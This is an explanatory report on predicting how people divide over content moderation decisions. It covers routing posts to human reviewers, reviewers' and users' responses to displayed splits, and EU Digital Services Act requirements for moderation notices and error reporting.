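Opt-ICL came first overall at predicting both splits and individual labels. DeMeVa, the system by Ignatev and colleagues, prompted existing models with ten of each annotator's past labels and came second. The twinhter team trained a small BERT model on pairs of a text and an annotator. It did best on the paraphrase and inference tasks, where the same four people had labelled every item.

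The irony scores are the most relevant to moderation, because that dataset has 506 annotators and a yes-or-no label. A distance of 0.422 means that Opt-ICL's predicted share was off by 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that gave every item the most common split, regardless of its text, was off by 26 points. Sampling noise accounts for part of both figures, since each item has about five annotators, but the winner's lead over this baseline is still modest.

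Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe how the winning system works:

1. They started with Gemma-3-12B, before Google's training for chat, and trained it on more than 40 datasets in which people disagree or answers vary for other reasons.
2. They trained it further on each competition dataset. Each training example contained the ratings of one annotator only, so the model practised adapting to a person.
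3. To predict how someone would rate a new item, they put as many of that person's past ratings as would fit into the prompt, on average 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. They then read off the model's probability for each label.
4. They averaged these probabilities over the annotators who had rated the item.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm |
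|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.422 | 0.746 |
| Without annotators' demographics | 0.430 | 0.751 |
| With one past rating per annotator | 0.448 | 0.851 |
| Without training on the 40 other datasets | 0.450 | 0.749 |
| Without training on the competition dataset | 0.486 | 0.963 |

Past ratings helped on all four datasets, while demographics added almost nothing. This suggests that a forum would find a record of each rater's votes more useful than their demographics. The 40 datasets made a significant difference only for irony, and Sorensen and Choi don't know why. Training on the competition dataset helped on irony and sarcasm, which had tens of thousands of ratings, but not on the two small datasets.

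For sarcasm and inference, Opt-ICL's submitted split was halfway between the averaged probabilities and a count of one predicted answer per annotator (the median of the predicted ratings for sarcasm, and the most likely answer for inference). Sorensen and Choi chose this mixture because it scored better on test runs. But counting single answers makes splits more extreme, and the competition's distance measures reward extreme splits when panels are small. A forum that wants to know the real size of a minority should use only the averaged probabilities.

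The method is also slow. Predicting 18,693 irony ratings took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor, or about 4.5 seconds per rating. Predicting 20 users' votes on a post would take a minute and a half at that speed, although Sorensen and Choi expect better software could reduce the time.

### Spectrum Tuning

The first step of Opt-ICL used an early version of Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' method for teaching language models to match a range of answers. The method's training data includes survey responses, people's ratings of texts, random draws from known distributions and collections of interchangeable texts such as poems.

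Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several inputs and outputs in random order. The model is trained to predict only the outputs. When it predicts the first output, it has little information besides the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of answers. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to infer whose answers it is predicting. For a forum, the description could name the rater population, and the outputs could be one user's votes.

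Sorensen and colleagues compared three versions of three models on seven datasets that they had kept out of training. The versions were the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, the developer's instruction-tuned version for chat, and their own version, trained with Spectrum Tuning. On survey questions, they measured the average distance between a model's predictions and people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Gemma's distance was 0.094 for the pretrained version, 0.270 for the chat version and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. Across the 21 combinations of model and dataset, the chat version did worse than the pretrained one in 20. The Spectrum Tuning version did better than the pretrained one in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in one.

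Most of the benefit over chat models therefore comes from starting with a model that can still spread its answers. None of the seven datasets concerned moderation, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Companies often don't release the pretrained versions of their best models, so a forum that relies on a commercial service may not have this option.

### Five ways training goes wrong

**The model gives every post nearly the average split.** If users object to 20% of posts on average, a model can look well calibrated by predicting about 20% for every post. Its predictions will fall in a narrow band, and posts with higher predictions won't draw many more objections. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's soft Brier score with that of a constant prediction. The LeWiDi organisers included a similar baseline, which gives every item the most common split, and Leonardelli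 and colleagues report that two trained systems did worse than it on irony.

**It hedges on clear cases.** Training mostly on disputed posts can cause this, because the model rarely sees agreement. It then predicts that 15% of people will object to a greeting and only 80% to an explicit death threat. A team can catch the problem by testing the model on posts that 20 or more raters judged unanimously, as long as it scores the predictions against a second panel's ratings. The test should also include posts that look harmless but divide people, because the opposite mistake is common too. Ignatev and colleagues found that prompted models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward. In one of these items, a user reminisced about old coins and another replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic.

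**The model learns the habits of one pool of raters.** In the paraphrase data, one annotator used a score of 0 far more often than the others, and the prompted models reproduced this. That helps predict the annotator's scores, but it can mislead a forum whose users have different habits. This problem couldn't show up in LeWiDi-2025, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. A forum should keep some raters out of training and test the model on their votes on new posts. If it trained the model on crowd workers' labels, it should also test on votes from its own users. If the error on either group is much larger than on the training raters, the model's predictions depend partly on the training raters' habits.

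**The reasons don't match the number.** A model might write that nearly everyone would find the kitchen joke sexist and then predict that 34% would object. The rewards in both reinforcement learning studies depended only on the final number, so training didn't require the reasoning to support it. In Li and colleagues' supervised version, Gemini wrote the example reasoning after being given the split, which teaches a model to justify a number rather than work one out. One check is to hide the number, have people estimate it from the reasons alone, and compare their estimates with the model's. Another is to change the part of the post that the reasons cite. If the main reason for objecting is the word "kitchen", replacing it with "lobby" should lower the prediction.

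**Later training can remove the skill.** After a team trains a model to predict splits, it may train the model further on questions with one right answer, or a supplier may update the underlying model. The distances for chat models suggest that the model could then go back to putting nearly all its probability on one label. Its accuracy may even rise, so the usual tests won't reveal the loss. The team should keep a fixed set of posts labeled by large panels and score the model on it after every update.

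The loss appears reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to chat models, the models' average distance from the target splits fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from pretrained models. A team that needs both skills could therefore train for splits last. But the tuned models generally did worse than chat models on ordinary tests of ability, so it may be safer to keep a separate model for predicting splits.

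## Choosing which cases go to a human reviewer

Forum operators who can predict how people would divide over a post still have to decide which posts human reviewers should read. They may choose the posts that divide people, so that a person makes the value judgment, or the posts on which an automatic decision is likely to be a serious mistake. Many systems use one confidence number for both purposes, although each can require reviewing quite different posts.

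### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the loss is 5 for leaving up a harmful post, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for a human review. If *p* is the chance that a post is harmful, the expected loss is 5*p* for leaving it up and 1 − *p* for removing it.

| *p* | Leave up | Remove | Review | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 17% (1/6) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
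| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | nothing |

The expected cost of automatic removal is lower than that of leaving the post up when *p* is above 1/6. The expected cost of a review is lower than that of leaving the post up only if *p* is above 0.1, and lower than that of removal only if *p* is below 0.5. Reviews therefore reduce the expected cost when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, and they reduce it most at 1/6. At 0.5, a review saves nothing over removal, and the software should remove the post because a missed harm is much worse than a wrong removal.

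This result depends on the two mistakes having unequal costs. If both cost 1 and a review costs 0.3, review is worthwhile for posts scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and most worthwhile for an evenly split post. Both goals then lead to reviewing the same posts.

Yadav used the penalties of 5, 1 and 0.5 and took *p* to be the share of raters who called a comment toxic. Yadav acknowledges that a share of 50% then represents a contested value judgment, not a 50% chance that the action is objectively wrong. Using this share makes most sense if harm grows with the number of people who object. It also makes the decision depend on who the raters are. In the earlier example, 42% of adult users would call the message to the councillor harassment, but only 8% of trained reviewers would remove it under the rule. If *p* is 42%, the forum should send the message to a reviewer, and if it is 8%, the forum should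 leave it up.

The model also assumes that a review settles the case. Suppose instead that the reviewer is just one more person from the same population, who removes the post with probability *p*. The average cost of the reviewer's decision is then

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)5*p* = 6*p*(1 − *p*).

This is a weighted average of the costs of the two automatic decisions, so it can't be less than the lower one, and the forum also pays for the review. A review is worthwhile only if the reviewer adds something the raters lacked, such as the missing thread, knowledge of a dialect, or the authority to decide what the rule means. When people disagree over values, that authority may be all a reviewer can add.

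### One confidence number for two goals

Yadav tested whether the same signal can identify both contested comments and serious mistakes. The main model, a commercial one that returns probabilities instead of text, cost $0.000025 per comment. It scored 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Yadav included more disputed comments than ordinary traffic would contain.

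The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six were about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. Yadav compared two ways of ranking comments for review. One put the comments with toxicity scores closest to 50% at the top, following the usual definition of low confidence. The other used the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity, so a comment ranked high if several of those answers were uncertain.

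The table shows how well each ranking identified the quarter of comments that raters disagreed on most (AUROC, higher is better). The cost column summarises the average cost across different shares of comments handled by the software itself (lower is better).

| Ranking | Finding contested comments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score closest to 50% | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Uncertainty over six sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
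| Random order | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible order | 1.00 | 0.417 |

The sub-questions identified contested comments well but hardly reduced cost. Using the model's confidence reduced cost more, even though it identified contested comments no better than chance.

Choosing comments by the model's confidence failed to find disputes because the model was heavily overconfident. For example, it put the chance of toxicity at 96% for "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. Choosing by the sub-questions failed on cost because it tends to pick evenly split comments, where a review saves nothing at these prices.

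According to Yadav, confidence did better on cost largely by coincidence. The model overstated toxicity, so a score of 50% corresponded to a real share of about 24%, fairly close to the 1/6 where reviews reduce cost the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, ranking by closeness to 50% scored 0.554, worse than random order. Ranking by closeness to 1/6 scored 0.504, the same as the uncorrected confidence. A team that fixes its model's calibration but keeps sending reviewers the posts nearest 50% could therefore make its choices worse.

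Even a score of 0.504 is only about a third of the way from random order to the best possible order. Yadav also tried 15 combinations of costs, and confidence beat the sub-questions in 12 of them. The sub-questions did better only when a missed harm cost twice as much as a wrong removal. Five of the 15 combinations are weak evidence for either method because they set the cost of a review at 1. If a wrong removal also cost 1, no review in those five would have saved more than it cost.

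### Where the sub-questions stop working

The sub-questions helped general models find contested comments, but did not help specialist toxicity classifiers. On 435 comments scored by several models, the sub-questions raised the AUROC for finding contested comments from 0.56 to 0.61 for the cheap model and from 0.58 to 0.66 for a general language model. For Perspective, a toxicity classifier, the sub-questions had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the classifier's own confidence.

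Perspective was trained on Civil Comments, which may explain some of its advantage. But one version of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, was trained on a different dataset, and its confidence also did better than its sub-questions (0.645 against 0.605). A platform that already uses a specialist classifier should test that classifier's confidence before adding more questions.

The method then failed on a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, where the sub-questions scored 0.52 on 7,599 comments, close to chance. Yadav attributes this to a mismatch between the questions and the reasons people disagreed. The six kinds of toxicity came from Civil Comments' own categories, while raters in the second dataset were judging hate speech. The first dataset offers some support, because the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targeting also scored only 0.52 there. Every possible set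 of three questions about kinds of toxicity did better, so the low score wasn't due to the number of questions.

If this is right, a team needs to know roughly what its raters disagree about before it can write useful sub-questions. The second dataset's disputes are at least partly predictable, because Wawer and Chudziak reached 0.72 on the same corpus with agents prompted to take different moderators' perspectives.

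Posts that split raters into two opposing camps may be the hardest to identify. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and observed variance in people's ratings. The researchers also measured how far raters split into opposing camps on each item, and models often underestimated the split where it was strongest. A review queue based on such predictions would therefore tend to miss the most divisive posts.

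### Would knowing the real disagreement help?

Even predicting disagreement perfectly might not help a platform catch a model's errors. Bisharat and colleagues tested this on their Instagram comments, calling a comment contested if no severity level received at least four of the five votes. About three-quarters of the comments were contested. The model made errors 1.9 times as often on these comments as on the others, but its uncertainty identified them with an AUROC of only 0.54. With five votes per comment, chance partly determines which comments count as contested, so this AUROC is somewhat lower than it should be.

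The researchers then ranked the comments for review in several ways, removed the top 30%, and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 77.0% when they ranked by the model's confidence and 75.0% when they ranked by the annotators' actual disagreement, which would not be available to a deployed system. Combining the two gave 77.2%, a gain over confidence alone that could easily be due to chance.

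With half the comments removed, the combination reached 82.8%, compared with 79.7% for confidence. Bisharat and colleagues warn that part of this gain is artificial. Removing comments with close votes, whose majority labels are unreliable, leaves an easier test. The same bias favoured the disagreement ranking when 30% of comments were removed, yet that ranking still did worse than confidence. This is good evidence that, on this dataset, knowing where people disagree adds little when looking for the model's errors.

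The researchers recommend using the model's confidence to choose which cases go to a human reviewer, and the predicted split to describe how divided people are. This makes sense if the goal is to match the majority label, but there are several reasons to doubt that routing should be judged by accuracy against that label.

The test doesn't measure what happens after a comment reaches a reviewer. Suppose the model is wrong about two comments, and 95% of reviewers would give the majority's answer on the first but only 60% would on the second. Removing either comment raises the accuracy score by the same amount, but a reviewer is much more likely to correct the first mistake. If the model were right about the second comment, a single reviewer would have a 40% chance of changing the right answer to a wrong one.

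The test also counts all errors equally, while a platform may care mostly about severe harassment. The researchers trained one version of their model on majority labels and another on splits. The two versions gave different labels to 19% of comments, but for only 2% did they disagree about whether the comment was severe. If only severe comments go to a reviewer, the choice between the versions hardly matters.

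Some platforms want a person to decide contested cases even when the software would probably match the majority. Accuracy can't measure how well a system selects these cases, so a platform could instead have several reviewers judge a sample of the selected posts, then record how often they disagreed and whether the disagreements led to a clearer rule.

### Venire's panels on Reddit

Moderators on Reddit usually decide cases alone, so the outcome can depend on which moderator takes the case. In an earlier study of one large Reddit community, two moderators who judged the same comment disagreed 23% of the time. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that selects cases for several moderators to vote on.

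Venire adds a moderator's ID to the text of a comment, and a small BERT model predicts how that moderator would decide. The model can learn from ordinary moderation logs, which record one decision per comment and who made it. Repeating the prediction for every moderator gives the expected split of the team's decisions. Venire recommends a panel review if it predicts that less than 70% of the team would agree, or that at least 80% would disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered.

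To test which cases should get a panel, Koshy and colleagues ran simulations on the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which five people had rated each comment. They drew one rating as the first moderator's decision. If the case went to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third if the first two disagreed. They then checked how often the result matched the majority of all five.

The most effective rule sent a case to a panel when the first decision differed from the predicted majority. It sent just over 30% of cases to panels and achieved almost the same consistency as sending all of them. Choosing the cases with the highest predicted disagreement found more disputes than random selection but did not seem to improve consistency. Koshy and colleagues explain that when people are evenly divided, the result of another vote is nearly random.

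If a share *p* of moderators hold the majority view, a panel of three returns that view with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The table compares this with a single moderator.

| Share with the majority view | One moderator | Panel of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

Panels help most when about a fifth of moderators dissent. They work even better if the system calls them only after an unusual first decision. Suppose 80% of moderators would remove a post, and the system correctly predicts this. It then calls a panel only if the first moderator votes to keep the post, which happens 20% of the time. The other two panel members will both vote to remove it 64% of the time, so the final decision matches the majority in 80% + 20% × 64%, or about 93%, of cases. Using a panel for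 every case would achieve only 90%, because panels would sometimes overturn a typical first decision.

A real system has to estimate the majority view, and that gets harder with less data. Koshy and colleagues repeated the simulation with crowd workers who applied a rule against rudeness used by the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView. They trained the model on 3,280 comments with one label each. About 60% of cases then had to go to panels to match the consistency of sending every case to a panel.

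The crowd workers were no better than the model at predicting disputes. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether at least five of six other raters would agree. Both they and the model were right 62% of the time. But the reported precision and recall imply that only about 39% of the comments were disputed, so someone who always predicted agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. The model's AUROC was 0.63, a little better than chance.

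The researchers interviewed eight Reddit moderators about the idea, and six moderators later tried the system in a sandbox while pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. Most of the eight liked having a built-in way to get a second opinion, and four thought it would help train new moderators. Five worried about the extra work and three about delay. One said that if an answer takes three days, the post no longer matters. Another suggested acting on the post at once and letting a panel reverse the decision later.

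In the sandbox, five of the six moderators considered a panel when the model's predictions differed from their own decision, and two did so because the model predicted a split among moderators. Their usual practice was therefore close to the rule that worked best in the simulations. No community used Venire on live cases in this study. Real logs may also make the model's predictions less accurate, because moderators choose which cases to handle. For example, if a moderator avoids political arguments, the logs will contain few decisions that help predict how they would judge one.

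### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers with a stated rate of success. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, use it to decide when a moderator should review a comment. For the toxicity label, it works like this:

1. The team sets aside labelled comments that the classifier has not trained on.
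2. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, here the majority label.
3. It finds the value that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new comment, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%.

If the classifier gives "toxic" 80% and "not toxic" 20%, only "toxic" remains and the software can act. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both labels remain and the comment goes to a moderator. Across many comments, the remaining labels will include the majority label about 90% of the time, as long as new comments resemble the ones set aside. That rate is an average, so it can be lower for a particular dialect or target group. The method also doesn't limit the moderators' workload, because a poor classifier will leave both labels on more comments.

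The framework predicts disagreement separately, using a second output of the same model. The scale runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, and conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction. The moderator sets a threshold, and any comment whose interval extends above it goes to review. The moderator can therefore send more of the contested comments to review without changing the confidence level required for the software to act on the others.

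The intervals were too wide to be very informative. With the simplest method, they covered about 0.64 of the scale. A comment with a predicted disagreement of 0.3, equivalent to an 85–15 split, would have an interval reaching 0.62. A moderator who wanted to see only comments at least as divided as 70–30 (0.6 on the scale) would therefore receive it. This method adds the same margin to every prediction, so it has the same effect as lowering the threshold and doesn't change which comments rank as most disputed.

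Villate-Castillo and colleagues report that when the framework was tuned to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, it also flagged 55 to 65% of the others in most settings. If 1,000 of a platform's 10,000 daily posts were ambiguous and the framework flagged 56% of the rest, moderators would receive 850 ambiguous posts and 5,040 others, so only about one in seven of the posts they reviewed would be ambiguous.

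The test for toxicity did better. The classifier had mislabeled about 41% of the comments on which both labels remained. Training one model to predict both toxicity and disagreement improved results only slightly, with the best combined model raising the F1 score for toxicity from 71.6 to 72.5. All of these models used DistilBERT, a small language model, so newer models may produce narrower intervals.

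*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from conformal prediction to compare four small open language models with individual annotators. It reports that the models' uncertainty generally rose with human disagreement, though the link was weak on one of the four datasets. When models gave a rating that no annotator had chosen, larger models were more confident than smaller ones. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to reviewers would miss these confident answers. Some of them may not be errors, though, because most comments had only five or six annotators, and someone in a larger panel might have chosen the model's rating. Ratings that no annotator had chosen were rarest in the dataset with about 32 annotators per comment.

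Lai and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to the reviewers whose judgments least resemble the model's. This could bring in knowledge the model lacks, but it could also favour reviewers with unusual rating habits. The researchers did not test this idea, and their study gives no evidence that it would improve decisions.

### Choosing a signal and limiting the workload

A platform that wants fewer serious mistakes should rank posts by the net benefit of reviewing them, which is the expected loss from the better automatic action minus the cost of a review. To calculate this, the platform needs calibrated probabilities, which it can get by fitting a calibration map to individual votes, and it must decide explicitly whose votes count. It should stop sending posts to reviewers when the net benefit reaches zero, even if reviewers have time left.

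If the platform wants human reviewers to decide contested posts, it should rank posts by predicted disagreement. It should first check the ranking against its own raters' votes to confirm that it finds real disputes. If the goal is consistency between moderators, the best signal for choosing cases for review in Venire's simulations was a first decision that differed from the predicted majority.

A platform with several of these goals should give each its own queue and a fixed share of reviewers' time. If it adds the scores together, posts expected to divide people evenly may crowd out those where a review would prevent a serious mistake. Reviewers should also check a small random sample of confident decisions, since a model that fails to detect a coded slur may have high confidence in its decision and predict that no one would object.

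Panels add more work than the share of cases suggests. Each panel needs one extra vote, and a second if the first two moderators disagree. Sending 30% of cases to panels therefore adds 30 to 60% more votes, and sending 60% adds 60 to 120%. Selected cases may also take longer than average, because the software handles the easy ones. One moderator in the Venire interviews compared the job to factory work and stressed getting through the queue with as little damage to oneself as possible.

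A growing backlog also changes which posts are worth reviewing. If delay and fatigue raise the cost of a review from 0.5 to 0.7, a review is worthwhile only when *p* is between 14% and 30%, instead of between 10% and 50%. Above a cost of about 0.83, no review is worthwhile. A platform that cuts its review staff should therefore recalculate these limits before deciding which posts to send to the remaining reviewers.

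## What moderators and users do with a reported split

After a platform chooses which posts its reviewers should read, it has to decide what else to show them. A reviewer who sees that 45% of colleagues would remove a post may think harder about it, or may follow the 55% who wouldn't.

No published experiment appears to have tested how seeing a predicted split affects moderators' decisions. Bisharat and colleagues recommend displaying the split but tested only the model's output. Wawer and Chudziak do not settle whether their way of choosing cases improves real moderation. The closest evidence comes from Venire's sandbox, where Koshy and colleagues showed six moderators predicted votes but had no comparison group. The remaining evidence comes from related tasks.

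### Second opinions and reliance on AI

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested what people do when they see another person's judgment beside an AI's. In their first experiment, 428 crowd workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the answers of the same AI model, which classified 15 reviews correctly and 5 incorrectly. Three of the four groups also saw an earlier judgment by another crowd worker. These judgments matched the AI's on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

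The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers that they rejected. Seeing a peer's judgment reduced over-reliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, with the largest reduction when peers disagreed with the AI most often. But it also increased under-reliance, by 0.14 standard deviations with the peers who agreed with the AI most often and 0.17 with the middle group.

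Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The AI gave three right answers for every wrong one, so each percentage point of extra under-reliance offset a three-point reduction in over-reliance. Participants also took longer, and became more confident in their correct decisions.

A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. This is relevant to a reported split because the split is itself a model's prediction. In a third experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI.

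The film reviews had right answers, because each reviewer had also given the film a star rating and the dataset leaves out middling ratings. If informed reviewers divide 55 to 45 over a post, there is no right answer, so a moderator can't be said to over-rely on the AI or wrongly reject its verdict. The result may still apply to clear posts, where a prediction of disagreement could lead moderators to reject a correct verdict. Such predictions could often be wrong, since Bisharat and colleagues' models fitted the votes worst on unanimous comments. A reported split can also push moderators to accept a verdict, since "95% of reviewers would remove this" puts more pressure on them than one peer's opinion does.

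### When extra information misleads

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to write keyword rules for when to trust a toxicity classifier, such as reporting a comment if it contains a certain word and the classifier labels it toxic. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those the classifier had been trained on, and half with Reddit comments, on which it did much worse. Even when the classifier was at least 93% confident that a Reddit comment was toxic, it was right only 58% of the time.

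Each source of comments had four groups of 30. The first group saw nothing from the model and wrote plain keyword rules. The second saw the model's verdicts, the third saw the verdicts and the words behind each one, and the fourth saw all of this plus a list of the words the model relied on most often.

The participants' rules made the classifier more precise on both sources. On Reddit, however, people who saw the word list wrote less precise sets of rules than people who saw only the model's verdicts or nothing from the model. The researchers suggest that the list led people to choose common words that are poor signs of toxicity, such as one swear word. But 59% of people chose that word whether they saw the list or only the verdicts. It was not among the ten most popular choices of people who saw nothing from the model, so the verdicts alone may have been enough to mislead people.

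None of the groups saw a split, and writing rules is different from judging posts. The experiment mainly shows that a test of split displays must include posts where the prediction is wrong. When the researchers ran a weak version of their model on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

### Showing doctors why experts disagree

The closest example of a display of expected disagreement comes from medicine. *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (Schaekermann, 2020) simulated an AI assistant that marked ambiguous cases in medical recordings and explained why experts might classify them differently. This assistant led experts to review a larger share of the contentious cases than one that gave only labels and uncertainty estimates. How accurately experts corrected the assistant's labels depended on whether the arguments it displayed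 were relevant.

In a separate experiment with ten medical generalists, reading specialists' discussions of difficult cases improved comprehension and diagnostic accuracy. Both experiments used discussions between real experts, so they show the effect of accurate reasons. A moderation model would have to predict the reasons as well as the split, and could get either wrong. Even so, the results support showing a moderator the main reason on each side along with the percentage.

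### How the public responds to disagreement

Research on science communication gives some idea of how users might respond. In a 2020 review of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that audiences tended to react badly to reports that experts disagreed, while error ranges and other numerical uncertainty usually did no harm and sometimes helped. Also in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty reduced trust in a number only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of figures.

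A reported split belongs to both categories because it is a number that describes disagreement. The experiments also concerned facts, such as unemployment or global warming, where the audience can reasonably take expert disagreement to mean that nobody knows the answer yet. Disagreement among users about whether a joke is hateful is itself the finding, so it needn't make the platform look ignorant, though it is unknown whether users see it that way.

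In December 2016, Facebook began marking news stories as "disputed" when fact-checkers had rated them false. A year later it replaced the marks with related articles, explaining that a strong visual warning could entrench the belief it was meant to correct. The word also described the stories poorly, because it suggested an open question when they were false. A platform that uses the same word for false claims and for divided opinions will mislead people about one or the other.

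In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), researchers showed Facebook users in the United States moderation decisions randomly attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it. A percentage from imagined users is a weaker basis for a decision than a jury, since nobody has deliberated or even voted, so it probably won't persuade many people that removing their post was fair.

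### Users, moderators and software on the same comments

A predicted public split will sometimes contradict the platform's decision. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared decisions on ten real comments from AOL's news site, two each for violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and the exposure of private details. The company that runs the comment sections surveyed 863 registered users, asking whether each comment should stay. Its software and its paid moderators had already made decisions on the same comments. The users didn't see those decisions or any split.

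Users would have left comments up in 66% of their decisions. The software had published 70% of the comments by default, subject to a later human check, and the moderators approved 50%. Users agreed with the software 65% of the time and with the moderators 54% of the time. Since the moderators approved half the comments, random answers would have matched them 50% of the time.

The difference between 65% and 54% comes entirely from four comments, because the software and the moderators agreed on the other six. Barnoy gives a narrow margin of error for it (9 to 11 points), but the margin is narrow because there were many users. A different set of ten comments could give quite a different result.

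The answers about individual comments are more useful here. Both the software and the moderators blocked one personal attack that 56% of users would have left up. If the notice sent to the comment's author had included the users' split, the author would have seen that most users opposed the removal.

The users' reasons also show why the wording matters. In 35% of the decisions to leave a comment up, the user said that it was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. If everyone who wanted a comment removed also thought it was toxic, users considered the comments toxic in about 57% of decisions but wanted them removed in 34%. "About half of people would find this hateful" therefore doesn't imply that half would remove it. People who agree that a comment should be removed may also disagree about which rule it breaks. When users gave one of the five categories as their reason for removing a comment,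 their choice differed from the researchers' category 39% of the time.

### What a percentage does to a notice

Suppose a platform removes a comment and tells the author, "About half of people would find this hateful." No experiment has measured what authors do next, but some effects are easy to foresee.

Acceptance of the decision could fall, because the author already disagrees with it and now learns that half the public may too. But an author who had assumed that everyone would take the comment as a joke might learn from the same sentence that many people might not. The notice would also have to say that the figure is a prediction, because otherwise the author will reasonably assume that the platform asked people.

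Appeals would probably rise if removal notices included the reported split. Suppose trained reviewers divide 55 to 45 in favour of removal on each of 10,000 removed comments, and a new reviewer decides each appeal independently. If 5% of users appeal, about 225 get their comments back. If seeing the split raises the appeal rate to 15%, about 675 do. The comments are equally contested in both cases, so the outcome depends largely on who appeals, which favours confident users with time to spare. It would be fairer to send such cases to a panel before removing anything.

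A precise score is easier to **game**. An author who sees the score fall from 52% to 49% after changing one word can keep editing the comment until it passes. This does no harm if the comment becomes less hateful, but replacing a slur with an emoji can lower the score without changing the message. A removal already shows that a comment exceeded the threshold, but an exact percentage also shows by how much. Telling authors only that "trained reviewers often disagree about comments like this" reveals less and still helps them decide whether to appeal.

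A platform could test all three effects by randomly varying the notice and recording how many authors appeal, how many appeals succeed and how many authors repost the same message in a disguised form.

### Duties under the EU Digital Services Act

In the European Union, a notice about a moderation decision must contain more than a percentage split. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. The statement must set out the facts and circumstances behind the decision, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under it, and how to challenge the decision.

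Telling a user that "about half of people would find this hateful" doesn't identify which rule the comment broke or explain how. But if the platform's software removes comments when the predicted share of people who would find them hateful is above a set level, that prediction is probably one of the circumstances the platform has to disclose. The platform can't avoid this problem by leaving the number out of the notice if it still uses the number to decide.

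A notice like this one would meet the main requirements:

> We removed your comment because the words "I hope someone breaks your legs" break rule 4, which forbids wishing injury on a person. Software flagged the comment and a trained reviewer decided to remove it. Reviewers sometimes disagree about comments like yours. You can complain to us free of charge within six months. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or to court.

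The sentence about reviewers is optional under Article 17.

Article 20 covers complaints to online platforms but exempts most small companies. Users have at least six months to complain, and platforms must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and platforms may not make them by automated means alone, so running the prediction again is not enough. It is also hard to call a process non-arbitrary when 45% of reviewers would have decided the other way. In such cases, the platform could use a panel, or write a clearer rule and apply it to earlier complaints about the same kind of comment.

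### Stating an error rate when people differ

Article 15 requires regular public reports on content moderation but exempts most small companies. The reports must include indicators of automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The article has no rule for counting errors when informed reviewers disagree.

When reviewers disagree, the usual solution is to treat the majority's answer as correct, which can make two very different systems look alike. In an invented example, a platform checks each system's decisions on 1,000 posts. Trained reviewers nearly all agree on 800 of the posts and are divided on the other 200.

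| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear posts wrongly removed | 16 | 40 |
| Clear posts wrongly left up | 8 | 20 |
| Divided posts given the less common answer | 70 | 34 |
| Error rate against the majority | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Error rate on clear posts | 3.0% | 7.5% |

System B makes two and a half times as many clear mistakes, but the overall rate doesn't show this. Whether a system flags too much or too little also matters. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, smaller classifiers trained for the task scored fairly close to GPT-5.6 Terra overall, but they missed implicit sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much.

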